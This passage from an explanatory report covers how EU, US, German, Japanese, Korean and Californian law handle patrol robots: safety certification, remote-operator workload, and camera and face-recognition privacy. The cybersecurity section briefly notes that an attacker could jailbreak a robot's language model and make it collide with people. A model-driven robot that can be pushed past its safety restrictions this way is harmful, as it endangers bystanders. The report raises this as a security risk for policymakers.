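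The amending regulation lists the parts of the AI Act that the new machinery rules must reflect, including quality management, record-keeping and the reporting of serious incidents. It omits the Act's separate duties on deployers, such as assigning competent people to oversee a high-risk system. A security company that leaves an untrained receptionist to oversee its robots at night might therefore breach national workplace law but not the new machinery rules.

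The amendments also narrow the definition of a "safety component". A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure endangers people or property. An explanatory passage excludes AI that serves only convenience, automation or performance. On a patrol robot, the definition would cover software that stops the robot before it hits a child, but normally not software that spots intruders. Route-planning software is harder to classify because the maker may present it as automation, but an error could send the robot down a flight of steps.

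The AI Act does not apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the amendments did not change this exclusion. The Act has no equivalent general exemption for the police. Some police and biometric uses are high-risk under a separate list, and the requirements for those uses apply from 2 December 2027.

This does little to make a purpose-built police robot physically safe. The product rules depend on the Machinery Regulation, which excludes that robot, and the separate list of police uses covers uses such as evaluating evidence, not avoiding collisions. So neither law requires an outside body to check whether the robot can recognise a person in its path.

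### Cybersecurity

A robot that passes every collision test is still dangerous if a stranger can take it over. Security researchers have reported serious flaws in commercial robot dogs, including undocumented remote access and weaknesses that could let an attacker control them. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) warn in *Embodied AI* of a newer problem in robots that run on language models. An attacker may be able to "jailbreak" the model (get it to ignore its safety restrictions) and then make the robot collide with someone. An attacker who gains access only to a patrol robot's cameras can still learn where the guards are.

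The Machinery Regulation requires protection against tampering that could make a machine dangerous. According to IBF Solutions, the Commission's expert group approved guidance on this requirement on 5 November 2026, and the Commission has published it. The requirement concerns physical safety, so stealing a robot's video without affecting its movements is mostly a matter for other laws.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, is broader. It covers most products that connect to a device or network. Makers must deliver them without known exploitable vulnerabilities and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, the duty to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting began on 11 September 2026. Makers must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours, and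 the duty also covers products already on the market.

The maker can again do the assessment itself for most products. The Act excludes products developed or modified exclusively for national security or defence, but has no general exclusion for police equipment. A purpose-built police robot may therefore need secure software under EU law even though the machinery rules do not require it to have safe brakes.

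### American agencies mostly act afterwards

The United States has no general equivalent of the Machinery Regulation. Federal Communications Commission rules require authorisation of a robot's radio transmitter before sale, mainly to limit radio interference. A maker may pay a laboratory to certify the whole robot because a customer or insurer asks for it, but no federal law generally requires such a certificate to sell a patrol robot.

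The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates employers. It has no standard specifically for robots, but every employer it covers has a general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards that could kill or seriously injure them. OSHA can inspect a workplace after a complaint or an accident, order the employer to correct a hazard and impose a fine. Employers must report a worker's death within eight hours, and an amputation or hospital admission within 24 hours. OSHA also requires many kinds of workplace electrical equipment to be certified by a laboratory it recognises. This is an outside check before use, but it mainly guards against electric shock and fire.

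OSHA protects workers, so it can act if a security robot injures a guard but has much less power if the robot injures a shopper. Federal OSHA also does not cover state and local government employees. Some states have their own programmes that do, but Texas and Florida do not, so no OSHA programme would cover a city police officer hurt by a robot there.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission regulates consumer products. Companies must tell it within 24 hours of learning about a defect that could create a substantial hazard, and the commission can seek a recall. It can also set mandatory standards, though it has none for patrol robots. A robot dog sold to hobbyists would probably count as a consumer product, but a patrol robot leased only to businesses probably would not, even if hundreds of people walk past it every day.

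Both agencies therefore offer little protection to a bystander in a privately owned shopping centre. The owner can refuse to admit the robot, and an injured bystander can claim compensation, but there may be no federal safety regulator clearly responsible for preventing the accident.

### Permission to use the pavement

State and local governments have more control over robots on public pavements. Virginia passed the first state law on "personal delivery devices" in 2017, and more than twenty states now have one. These laws typically limit weight and speed, and many require insurance and a label identifying the operator. Pennsylvania's 2020 law allows devices weighing up to 550 pounds (about 250 kg) without cargo, at up to 12 miles per hour in pedestrian areas. A robot of that weight and speed could badly injure someone, but these laws generally do not require an independent test of whether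 it can detect a pedestrian.

Most of these laws define the device as one that carries goods, so a robot that only patrols may not qualify for the access they grant. Its access then depends on local rules about the use of public space. In 2017, an animal charity in San Francisco used a Knightscope K5 to patrol the pavement around its building, and the city told the charity to get a permit or face fines of up to $1,000 a day. The charity withdrew the robot. The permit rule applied because the robot was on public ground, and the city could not have used it for a robot in a private car park.

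Cities have used this power in very different ways. *Make Room for Robots* (Lina Moe and Clinton Andrews, Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) describes detailed rules for delivery robots in Los Angeles, including speed and weight limits and a data-sharing requirement. Toronto, Knoxville and Jackson have banned delivery robots from pavements and bike lanes. In Chicago, more than 4,300 people had signed a petition to pause the city's trial by mid-April 2026. Over a quarter of them also reported incidents, including collisions, injuries and blocked wheelchairs. The signers were not a random sample, so their reports do not establish how often robots cause harm, but they do show that a permit scheme needs a way to collect complaints.

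South Korea requires outdoor robots to pass a safety test before they can use pavements. Korean traffic law used to treat these robots as vehicles, which kept them off pavements unless they had a special exemption. Since late 2023, certified robots have been allowed to use pavements much as pedestrians do. They may weigh up to 500 kg and travel at up to 15 km/h, with lower speed limits for heavier models. The tests cover functions such as emergency stopping and obstacle detection, and the operator must have insurance. The scheme is open to patrol robots as well as delivery robots.

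Korean certification fills a gap in the EU and American rules. A CE marking does not entitle a robot to use a pavement, and American delivery laws can grant access without an outside safety check. But a robot that stays on private land does not need Korean certification.

### Should certification be compulsory?

Perlo and colleagues call for mandatory testing and certification of "embodied AI", meaning systems that perceive and act in the physical world. They argue that current rules for robots don't suit systems that are highly autonomous or that learn continuously. One of their reasons is the "reality gap", where a model trained in simulation behaves differently on a real street. A buyer cannot see this gap in a demonstration. A maker under pressure to sell has little reason to look for it, so an independent test would at least require someone else to check.

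Deciding what to test is difficult. Without an agreed test for learned behaviour, a compulsory certificate might cover only what is easy to measure, and a major software update could put its validity in doubt. Perlo and colleagues also want more safety research and industry-led standards, which would help. They warn that new rules could make safety worse if lawmakers ignore existing ones, and cite the overlap between the AI Act and the machinery rules as a source of confusion. The 2026 amendments were partly an attempt to remove that overlap.

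Moe and Andrews suggest that cities start with the powers they already have, and say this requires no new state or federal authority. They suggest officials ask what kind of space a robot occupies, how it interacts with people and what infrastructure it depends on. A robot on a pavement already has to comply with disability access law and local permit rules, much as a food cart does. A city can also use its contracts and permits to require incident reports, accessibility audits and limits on the data a robot keeps about passers-by.

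This is quicker than waiting for a national certification scheme, and it lets a city respond to local problems such as a narrow pavement outside a school. But some state delivery-robot laws restrict what cities may add, and a permit for public space does not cover a robot inside a shopping centre. Few cities employ anyone who could assess a braking system or a neural network. If every city wrote its own technical test, makers would face dozens of tests, most of them probably poor.

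Moe and Andrews also recognise that existing rules can fail to cover how a whole fleet behaves. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo robotaxis treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops, as the rules required. But so many requested remote help at once that cars froze and blocked junctions. Testing one car would not necessarily have revealed the problem, so certification can miss such failures too.

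The two proposals are compatible. A national or international body could test the functions that are the same everywhere, such as emergency stopping, while each city decided where and when robots may operate. For functions without a settled test, a city could require the company to provide a "safety case", a structured argument, supported by evidence, that its system is safe. Moe and Andrews point to proposed Californian rules that would require one for autonomous vehicles. A safety case is more useful than a company's assurance that it follows best practice because outside experts can challenge it, but the city would have to pay those experts or make the company pay them.

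## What must a remote operator be able to do, and how many robots can one person watch?

Certificates and permits mostly cover the robot, but safety on patrol also depends on the remote operator, whose job few rules describe. The main laws on remote operation in the EU, the UK, Germany, Japan and California set no limit on how many patrol robots one guard may watch. The usual formula for calculating a limit gives too high a number, because it assumes that robots need help one at a time and that the guard is always alert.

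### Steering, advising, monitoring and dispatching

A security company may call everyone in its control room an operator, but they can have four quite different jobs. A person who steers is teleoperating the robot. A person who advises helps when the robot gets stuck, for example by confirming that it can pass a pallet on the left, while the software keeps control of the movement. Monitoring means watching video or waiting for alerts, and stopping the robot if something goes wrong. A dispatcher decides where the robot goes next and whether to send a human guard after it. (Authorising a weapon is a separate job, which armed forces regulate through their own rules.)

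California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has written similar distinctions into its regulations for driverless cars. Under California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a "remote driver" performs some or all of the driving in real time, including steering and braking. A "remote assistant" does not drive, but gives information or advice when the vehicle meets a situation it cannot manage, and can also give the vehicle a new goal. Dispatching is a further kind of remote support. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the department changed the first two definitions to match the car industry's standard vocabulary, after companies objected that the draft did not reflect how they divide the work.

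The line between advising and steering is the hardest to draw. When a remote assistant sketches a path around a parked van, the assistant is advising if the robot's software checks the path for people and can reject it, but steering a short stretch at a time if the software follows the path without checking it. The UK Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a call for evidence from December 2025, similarly treats suggesting a trajectory as assistance, but adds that assistance should not be safety-critical and that the driving system should keep final responsibility for how the vehicle drives.

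The distinction matters because a delay of several seconds is safe for advice but not for a steering command. It also affects staffing, because one guard may do all four jobs in a small control room at night. While that guard is steering one robot out of a flower bed, nobody is monitoring the other nine.

### What the EU lets a supervisor do

The European Union's Machinery Regulation defines a "supervisory function" as remote, non-permanent surveillance through a device that receives information or alerts and can send the machine limited orders. The supervisor therefore does not have to watch the robot constantly.

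Under Annex III, the supervisor must receive information that gives a "complete and accurate view" of the robot's operation, movement and safe positioning in the area where it travels and works. The information must also alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations that require intervention, including ones that have not happened yet.

A supervisor may only stop the robot, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The function must allow these actions only when the supervisor can see the robot's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the robot's protective devices are working. This condition makes sense for starting, because it is unsafe to start a robot without seeing what is in front of it. Read literally, though, it also applies to stopping, so a guard whose video had frozen could not send a stop command, which is almost certainly not the intention.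 A careful maker would avoid the problem by having the robot stop itself when its camera or a protective device fails.

The annex also requires that a machine be unable to operate when its supervisory function is not active, which could cause trouble for patrol robots. Since the surveillance is "non-permanent", this presumably means that the system must be switched on, not that someone must be watching the screen. But a robot that loses its signal in a basement car park can't send information or receive orders, so it is hard to call the function active. On this reading, the robot has to stop even if it could safely finish its round. The requirement for a supervisory function applies only "where relevant", which gives makers some room to argue that it doesn't apply to their robots.

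The list of permitted commands does not include steering. The Regulation counts a person who guides a machine by remote control as a "driver" and sets separate requirements for the machine. It must stop automatically if the driver loses control, if it receives a stop signal, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if a regular validation signal fails to arrive within a specified time. Each control unit must also clearly identify the machine it controls and affect only that machine, which is useful when several robots are controlled from one desk. A patrol robot that normally drives itself but lets a guard take over with a joystick would have to meet both sets of requirements.

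An autonomous robot's control system must perform its safety functions by itself, whatever the supervisor orders. If a guard presses "start" while a child is standing in front of the robot, the robot must not move. The robot must also either work inside an enclosed, protected zone, which is impractical in a shopping street, or carry devices that detect people, animals and obstacles.

The Regulation is a product law, so it places these duties on the maker. It does not set the supervisor's qualifications or location, a maximum delay, or a limit on how many robots one person may supervise. EU states may add their own rules to protect people while a machine is in use. The exclusion for machinery built specially for the police also applies to these duties, so EU law does not require a purpose-built police robot to have a supervisory function.

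### How far a robot travels before a person can stop it

Simple arithmetic shows why a supervisor cannot be the main protection against a collision. Take a robot that moves at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace. The link adds a total delay of 0.5 seconds, counting both the video on its way to the operator and the command on its way back. The operator takes one second to react. Before the brakes even start to work, the robot travels:

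1.5 m/s × (0.5 s + 1 s) = 2.25 m

If it then slows at 1.5 m/s², it needs another 0.75 m, for a total of 3 m. It can't stop in time for someone who steps out of a doorway two metres ahead unless it reacts by itself. With a sensor and brake that respond in 0.1 seconds, the same robot would stop in 0.9 m.

One second is also optimistic, because it assumes the operator is already looking at the right screen and only has to press a button.

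Germany is unusual in putting a number on the acceptable delay. Its rules come from the Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), a transport ministry ordinance on steering cars, buses and lorries remotely on public roads. The time from camera to screen plus the time from the controls to the vehicle's actuators may not exceed 0.2 seconds in total, unless the vehicle slows down. The lower speed is the one at which the vehicle covers no more ground during the longer delay than it would have covered in 0.2 seconds at its original speed:

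adjusted speed = current speed × 0.2 s ÷ actual delay

At 50 km/h with a delay of 0.25 seconds, the calculation gives 40 km/h. If the delay persists once the vehicle has slowed, the system recalculates from the new speed and gets 32 km/h, so a link that stays poor gradually slows the vehicle to a crawl.

The ordinance does not apply to pavement robots, but under its formula the robot in the example, with its half-second delay, would have to slow from 1.5 to 0.6 metres per second. A robot is much lighter than a lorry, so a regulator might reasonably accept a longer delay. But even with a delay of 0.2 seconds, Germany also requires the vehicle to have an emergency braking system and to bring itself safely to a standstill if it loses a connection that it needs for remote driving.

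### How many robots can one person handle?

Engineers use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can handle. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, developed the measure in the early 2000s. It depends on how long a robot can work before it needs attention (neglect time) and how long each intervention takes (interaction time):

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

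Suppose a patrol robot can work for 300 seconds on its own and then needs 20 seconds of help. The formula gives 300 ÷ 20 + 1 = 16 robots. While the operator helps one robot, the other 15 work on their own, and each needs help just as the operator finishes with the one before it.

Sixteen interventions of 20 seconds take 320 seconds, which is one robot's full cycle, so this schedule keeps the operator busy all the time. It also works only if the robots need help one at a time. Real robots get stuck when a delivery van blocks the path or a drunk person hugs them, and these events can overlap.

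In a standard queueing model, where working periods and interventions vary randomly around the same averages, a stuck robot in the fleet of 16 waits an average of about 54 seconds before the operator turns to it. On average, about three of the 16 robots are stopped, either waiting for help or receiving it. With eight robots, the average wait falls by about three-quarters, to about 13 seconds, and the operator is busy about half the time.

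Waits are even longer when requests arrive together. If a mobile network fails briefly and all 16 robots stop at once, the last one waits five minutes. The San Francisco power cut that stopped Waymo's robotaxis caused the same problem on a much larger scale. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for a legislative hearing, the cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. The city's dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and were on hold for 53 minutes during one call.

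A 54-second wait hardly matters if the robot has stopped in an empty warehouse, but it may matter a great deal if the robot is blocking a fire exit or a wheelchair ramp. A deployer should therefore base the number of robots per operator on the longest acceptable wait in the worst likely place, not on the fan-out.

### What happens to people who supervise machines

The formula also leaves out the decline in an operator's attention over time, which psychologists have known about since the 1940s. Norman Mackworth studied the problem because British radar operators were missing submarines towards the end of their watches. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in one-second steps. Twelve times in each half-hour it took a double step, which they had to report. They missed about 16% of the double steps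 in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three half-hours.

Video and alerts make supervising a robot less tedious than watching a blank dial, but people may overlook the failures of automation that usually works well. *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested this with participants who did two flight tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. They had to step in whenever the system missed a fault. Participants caught 82% of the missed faults when the system's reliability varied, but only 33% when it stayed constant. Guards are likely to be similarly poor at catching the mistakes of a patrol robot that behaves well night after night.

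Taking over from an automated system can be slow even for someone who is awake and willing. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control from an automated car at motorway speed, with no emergency and no deadline. Drivers with nothing else to do took between about 2 and 26 seconds, with a median of around 4.6. When they had been reading, the median rose to about 6 seconds. According to the Department for Transport, United Nations rules for automated lane-keeping give a driver at least ten seconds, which is enough for most people but not for the slowest in this experiment. A remote guard may well need longer than these drivers, who already had the road in front of them, because the guard first has to work out which robot needs attention, where it is and what it has been doing.

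Adding robots to an operator's team can eventually reduce what the whole team gets done. In *How Search and Its Subtasks Scale in N Robots* (2009), Wang, Lewis and colleagues had people control 4, 8 or 12 simulated robots in a search for disaster victims. When participants had to both direct the robots and look for victims through their cameras, performance improved from four robots to eight, then got worse from eight to twelve. Each robot achieved less as the team grew, and the operators' workload rose throughout. Those robots needed far more direction than a modern patrol robot, so the peak at eight does not establish a safe limit for guards today.

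In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Cummings and Mitchell estimated the delays that the simple formula ignores. They simulated one person supervising several drones and measured how long each drone spent waiting. Some of the waiting came from queues and some from the operator reorienting after switching between drones, but the largest part came from the operator failing to notice that a drone needed attention. Including these delays cut the number of drones one person was predicted to handle by up to 67%. In a highly automated system, where the operator dealt only with exceptions, the cut was still 36%. The same reductions would lower the figure of 16 patrol robots to about five and ten, respectively.

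None of these studies tested guards with patrol robots, and the laboratory participants lacked guards' experience and did not work twelve-hour shifts. The studies still give a deployer good reason to doubt a vendor's claim that one operator can watch twenty robots. A more reliable test would be to run the actual control room for several full night shifts, trigger some faults without warning and time the operators' responses.

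### Laws on remote operation

Legislators have paid more attention to remote operators of cars than to those of small robots.

| Rules | Machines per person | Training | Where the person works | Maximum delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | No limit | None set | No rule | None set |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| German ordinance | One at a time | Required | In Germany | 0.2 s, or a lower speed |
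| Japan's Road Traffic Act | No figure in the Act | No driving licence needed | Operator must declare it | No figure in the Act |
| California's driverless car rules | No fixed ratio | Required | May be abroad | None set for remote staff |

Germany regulates remote operators most closely, but its rules cover only those who steer the vehicle. The Bundesministerium für Verkehr's ordinance took effect in December 2025 and expires after five years. A remote driver must be at least 21, have held the right licence for three years and work for the vehicle's keeper, so the keeper cannot hire an outside service. The training covers delay, video errors, workload and "cybersickness", the nausea some people get from moving images. The driver takes a breath test for alcohol before each shift, and the control station then checks continuously that the driver is present and attentive. If the driver leaves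 or ignores a warning, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe stop.

These rules would suit a remote-controlled patrol car well, but they cover only passenger and goods vehicles on public roads, so they don't apply to robot dogs. They exempt the police and the army as far as their official tasks require, with due regard to public safety. A private security firm that steered a patrol car remotely would therefore have to comply, while a police force might not.

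California's rules, which took effect in April 2026, also cover remote assistants, who advise the vehicle rather than drive it. Remote drivers and assistants need training and certification for each type of task, and both must be able to immobilise the vehicle. A company that uses remote assistants must tell the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) how it decides how many should be available at a given time, but it chooses the number itself. According to the California State Assembly briefing, companies must also tell the DMV who their assistants are, but the DMV's January text appears to delete that requirement for assistants and keep it for remote drivers.

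In California, assistants and remote drivers need a valid driving licence, but the department has confirmed that a foreign one counts, so an assistant may be on another continent. Germany requires both the driver and the control equipment to be in the country. Distance can add delay, and a foreign control room is harder to inspect. In the UK, the Law Commission recommended an operating centre within Great Britain because of the difficulty of inspection, according to the law firm Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act*.

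Since July 2026, companies in California have also had to answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds, with staff who know what the vehicle is doing. This is arguably a better kind of rule than a fixed ratio. It requires companies to have enough staff without assuming that all vehicles need the same amount of help, and firefighters can tell whether a company is complying. The department would still have to check what happens when half the fleet stops at once, because the average answering time on quiet days is a poor guide to that.

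California's rules cover motor vehicles in autonomous mode on public roads, so they would presumably apply to a driverless police car like the one Raleigh is considering. They do not cover a robot that patrols a car park lift or an office corridor.

The UK has chosen to license the company instead of the individual. Section 12 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which is not yet in force, lets ministers create a licensing scheme for operators of vehicles with "no user in charge", where nobody in the vehicle is responsible for taking over. In its call for evidence, the Department for Transport proposed that operators should detect and respond to problems during journeys. It asked how many vehicles one assistant should be allowed to support, and also asked about training, health checks and working hours. In June 2026, the government was still consulting on safety principles (*Automated vehicles*,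 2026). TransportXtra's *Self driving technology framework consultation launched* reported that the government planned to consult again on the draft framework in the second half of the year.

The department expects the scheme to cover some unusual road vehicles, such as automated street sweepers. A driverless security vehicle on a public road could therefore plausibly need a licensed operator, though a robot inside a shopping centre would not.

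Japan's law covers machines closest in size and speed to a patrol robot. Since April 2023, its Road Traffic Act has treated "remotely operated small vehicles" much like pedestrians. They may be up to 120 cm long, 70 cm wide and 120 cm high, may not exceed 6 km/h and must have an emergency stop device. The operator must notify the prefecture's public safety commission in advance but does not need its permission. However, the category was designed mainly for delivery robots, and its definition refers to carrying people or goods. A robot that carries only cameras may therefore fall outside it, as it does under many American delivery-robot laws.

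### The moral crumple zone

When a supervised robot injures someone, its supervisor is an obvious person to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares a human operator with limited control over an automated system to the crumple zone of a car. The crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the operator absorbs the blame for the system's failure, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

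One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, misunderstood what was happening and stalled the plane. They made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that public accounts focused on those and paid too little attention to the automation, which had left the pilots with little practice and then returned control to them in an emergency.

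Elish relies on a few well-known accidents, which can show how blame shifts but not how often it does. Elish's idea can also excuse operators too easily. A guard who turns off the alerts to watch football deserves some of the blame, even if the employer designed the job badly. It is more useful to ask whether operators can actually perform the duties they are given.

German law passes this test for steering but not for some of the driver's other duties. The remote driver legally counts as the driver, but has only one vehicle to control, a fast link, proper training and an emergency braking system as backup. *Germany*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, notes that a driver must also put out a warning triangle after a breakdown, secure the load and wait at the scene of an accident. A person in a control room can do none of these things, and the ordinance does not clearly transfer them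 to anyone else.

Remote staff would face less of this risk under the British plans, because the licensed company would remain ultimately responsible for overseeing journeys even if it hired a contractor to do the work. In California, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can issue a notice to the manufacturer, not to the remote assistant. This protects the assistant, but it does less to deter the company because the notice has no specified penalty.

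The EU's machinery rules also help, because they require the maker to build a robot that avoids people on its own. A supervisor who can only stop, start or park the robot cannot fairly be blamed for failing to steer it around someone. The rules' weak point is the duty to alert the supervisor to dangerous situations. A maker worried about claims has a reason to send too many alerts, since each one is a record that the supervisor was warned. A supervisor who gets 200 alerts a night will start to ignore them, and if one of the ignored alerts was about a real danger, the record will count against the supervisor.

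Private patrol robots are probably where Elish's warning applies most strongly, because no law limits the guard's workload and the employer writes the job description. A contract may require the guard to "monitor all robots at all times", which nobody can do with twelve screens. If one of the twelve robots sends an alert three seconds before it knocks over a pedestrian, and the link takes half a second, the guard has two and a half seconds to respond. Drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment typically needed more than four seconds to take over a single car they were already sitting in. An accident report could accurately state that "the operator failed to respond to an alert", even though the guard had no realistic chance of preventing the collision. When a court decides who owes the pedestrian compensation, it should also consider that the employer chose the number of robots and the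 maker chose when to send the alert.

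## What limits what a patrol robot may record and whom it may identify?

The camera that lets a guard supervise a robot also records everyone the robot passes. In the EU, data-protection law covers that recording from the start, and the AI Act adds strict limits on live face recognition by the police. American law depends much more on who runs the robot. The Constitution limits what the police may do, but only slightly in a public street, and it hardly affects private guard companies.

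### What the sensors collect

Knightscope advertises that its K5 robot has 360-degree video, thermal imaging and two-way audio, and detects people, number plates and devices. The company's data sheet adds alerts for a "person of interest" and 30 days of raw video storage. The devices the robot detects are mostly phones. According to Dallas Innovates' *Safe & Secure*, it scans for Wi-Fi devices within 100 metres and can identify their type, carrier and MAC address, a hardware number that can distinguish one phone from another. Many phones now broadcast random addresses, which makes them harder to tell apart, but the scan can still detect the phones of people the camera cannot see.

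Robot dogs can also map a place. The ones New York's police bought in 2023 came with thermal cameras, microphones and a laser scanner that builds a 3D model of its surroundings, according to the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (2024). Such a model can reveal the layout of someone's home even if nobody is there.

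A patrol robot's view changes constantly, so its software has to find and mask every window it passes, whereas a fixed camera can be aimed away from a bedroom window once. The robot films at eye level, can look into parked cars and can follow a person around a corner. It also cannot switch its cameras off, because it needs them to avoid people. Privacy rules for robots therefore have to focus on what the software keeps. A sponsored article in National Geographic (2021) put the K5's output at more than 90 terabytes a year, most of which presumably shows nothing of interest to a guard.

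### A robot in a European street

The robot in the earlier example patrols a pedestrian street for a group of shop owners. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies because the robot's video shows recognisable people, even if nobody ever watches it. Number plates and phone addresses usually count as personal data too.

The shop owners need a lawful basis for recording. They can't realistically ask every passer-by for consent, so they would have to rely on "legitimate interests". This means showing that the recording is necessary for a genuine purpose and that the interests of the people recorded do not outweigh that purpose. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, expects owners to have evidence of a real problem, such as past break-ins, and to consider measures like better lighting first. Under its guidelines, the need for surveillance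 generally ends at the edge of the owner's property. A robot that patrols the street is therefore hard to justify, and some countries, including France, largely reserve the filming of public streets for public authorities. The same robot would be much easier to justify inside a locked shopping centre at night.

It is hard to notify people about a camera that moves. They can read a sign before they walk into a fixed camera's view, but a robot may approach them from behind. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar problem in a December 2025 case about ticket inspectors' body cameras in Stockholm. It held that the transport company collects the data directly from passengers and so must give them certain information immediately, although a warning sign can carry the most important points. By the same logic, the shop owners should put a notice on the robot's body and signs at both ends of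 the street.

The company would probably also need a data protection impact assessment, which is required before large-scale, systematic monitoring of a public area. One robot on one street may not count as "large-scale", but relying on that would be risky. If the assessment shows a high risk that the company can't reduce, the company must consult the regulator before the first patrol.

The GDPR sets no fixed limit on retention. In its guidelines, the Board assumes that owners will usually notice damage within a day or two, and it calls for a stronger justification the longer data is stored, especially beyond 72 hours. A company that used all 30 days of the K5's storage would need a strong justification.

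Face recognition is even harder to justify, because the GDPR prohibits using biometric data to identify people unless a listed exception applies, and the exceptions do not include a company's general wish for security. In 2021, the Spanish regulator fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million for scanning shoppers' faces to find people whom courts had banned from its stores.

### When may European police identify people live?

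Police forces in the EU follow a separate data-protection directive, and since February 2025 the AI Act has also restricted their use of "real-time remote biometric identification". This is software that compares people's faces, or other bodily features such as their gait, with a database as they pass, without their active involvement. For example, the K5 in Huntington Park, California, compared the faces of passers-by with police databases and alerted officers to matches, according to the newsletter article *What the Watchbot Sees*.

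The Act bans police from doing this in places open to the public, including privately owned ones such as shopping centres, unless it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- to find specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- to locate or identify suspects in listed serious crimes, such as murder, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

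Even then, the country must have passed a law that permits the use, and a court or independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, the police can start without approval if they apply for it within 24 hours. The approval must limit the time, the area and the people sought, so routine patrol with a standing watchlist could not meet these conditions. A court could let the police send a robot through a railway station for one afternoon to look for an abducted child, but the robot would have to stop matching faces when it left the station.

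Lawful searches also produce false alarms. Suppose the robot scans 5,000 faces that afternoon and the software wrongly matches one in 1,000. Officers would receive about five false alerts and at most one correct one. The Act therefore forbids decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person if they are based solely on the system's output.

The ban does not cover police who save the video and search it for faces the next day. Lighter rules for such searches apply from December 2027 and require authorisation in many cases. Number plates and phone signals are not biometric data, so a police robot could use them to track someone without breaching the ban. The ban also does not cover private guards unless they act on behalf of the police, but the GDPR still applies to them. The Act separately prohibits anyone from building a face-recognition database by indiscriminately harvesting faces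 from CCTV footage, which would probably include a robot's patrol video.

The AI Act does not apply in Great Britain. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because its policies left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where to place the cameras. Discretion over location would be a bigger problem with a robot, because its camera moves with it.

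### What the Fourth Amendment allows

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. Under *Katz v. United States* (1967), it does not protect what a person knowingly exposes to the public. An officer on a public street needs no warrant to watch people go by, and a police robot presumably doesn't either.

Homes have more protection. In *Kyllo* (2001), the Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they aimed a thermal camera at a house to learn what was happening inside. In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), it reached the same conclusion about officers who took a drug-sniffing dog onto a front porch. Police would probably also be conducting a search if they sent a robot dog onto a porch to scan for phones.

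*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) changed the rule for long-term records of people's movements. Investigators had obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone location data from phone companies. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that this was a search and generally required a warrant, even though many of the movements had been in public and the companies owned the records. Such a record reveals far more about a person's life than an officer could learn by following them for a day. The majority described its decision as narrow and said it did not cast doubt on conventional tools such as security cameras.

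A single robot that films the same commuter twice a week is probably closer to a security camera, while a police fleet that logs plates and phones across a city for months looks more like the tracking in *Carpenter*. In 2021, a federal appeals court applied that case to Baltimore's surveillance planes, which photographed most of the city in daylight and stored the images for 45 days. The court held that using the images to track people was a search. Another appeals court decided the same year that filming a house from fixed cameras for 18 months was not a search. So a robot's movement matters mainly because it can help build a more complete record of where someone has been.

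Courts may also need to reconsider older cases that allow police to look down from aircraft. Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project argues in Governing's *The Rising Call for Regulating Police Robots* that the assumptions in those cases do not fit a drone that can fly up to a window and zoom in. A ground robot that can stand outside a window all night raises a similar concern.

The Fourth Amendment doesn't normally restrict private guards, because it binds only the government. The main exception is a guard who acts as an agent of the police, for example by sending a robot past a suspect's flat at a detective's request. Some other laws do restrict private companies. Illinois requires a written release before a company collects a scan of someone's face, California generally requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, and Portland, Oregon, bars businesses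 from using face recognition in places open to the public. In 2023, the Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for security for five years after its system had wrongly flagged customers. But in many states, a company that only records video of its own car park faces few legal limits.

### Do local surveillance rules cover ground robots?

Some American cities require police to get council approval for surveillance equipment. Durham, North Carolina, adopted such rules in June 2026, after approving a $16 million contract with Axon, a police equipment company. GovTech reports that the contract includes a platform that puts live video feeds on one map and storage for third-party data, so a private robot's video could in principle be stored there.

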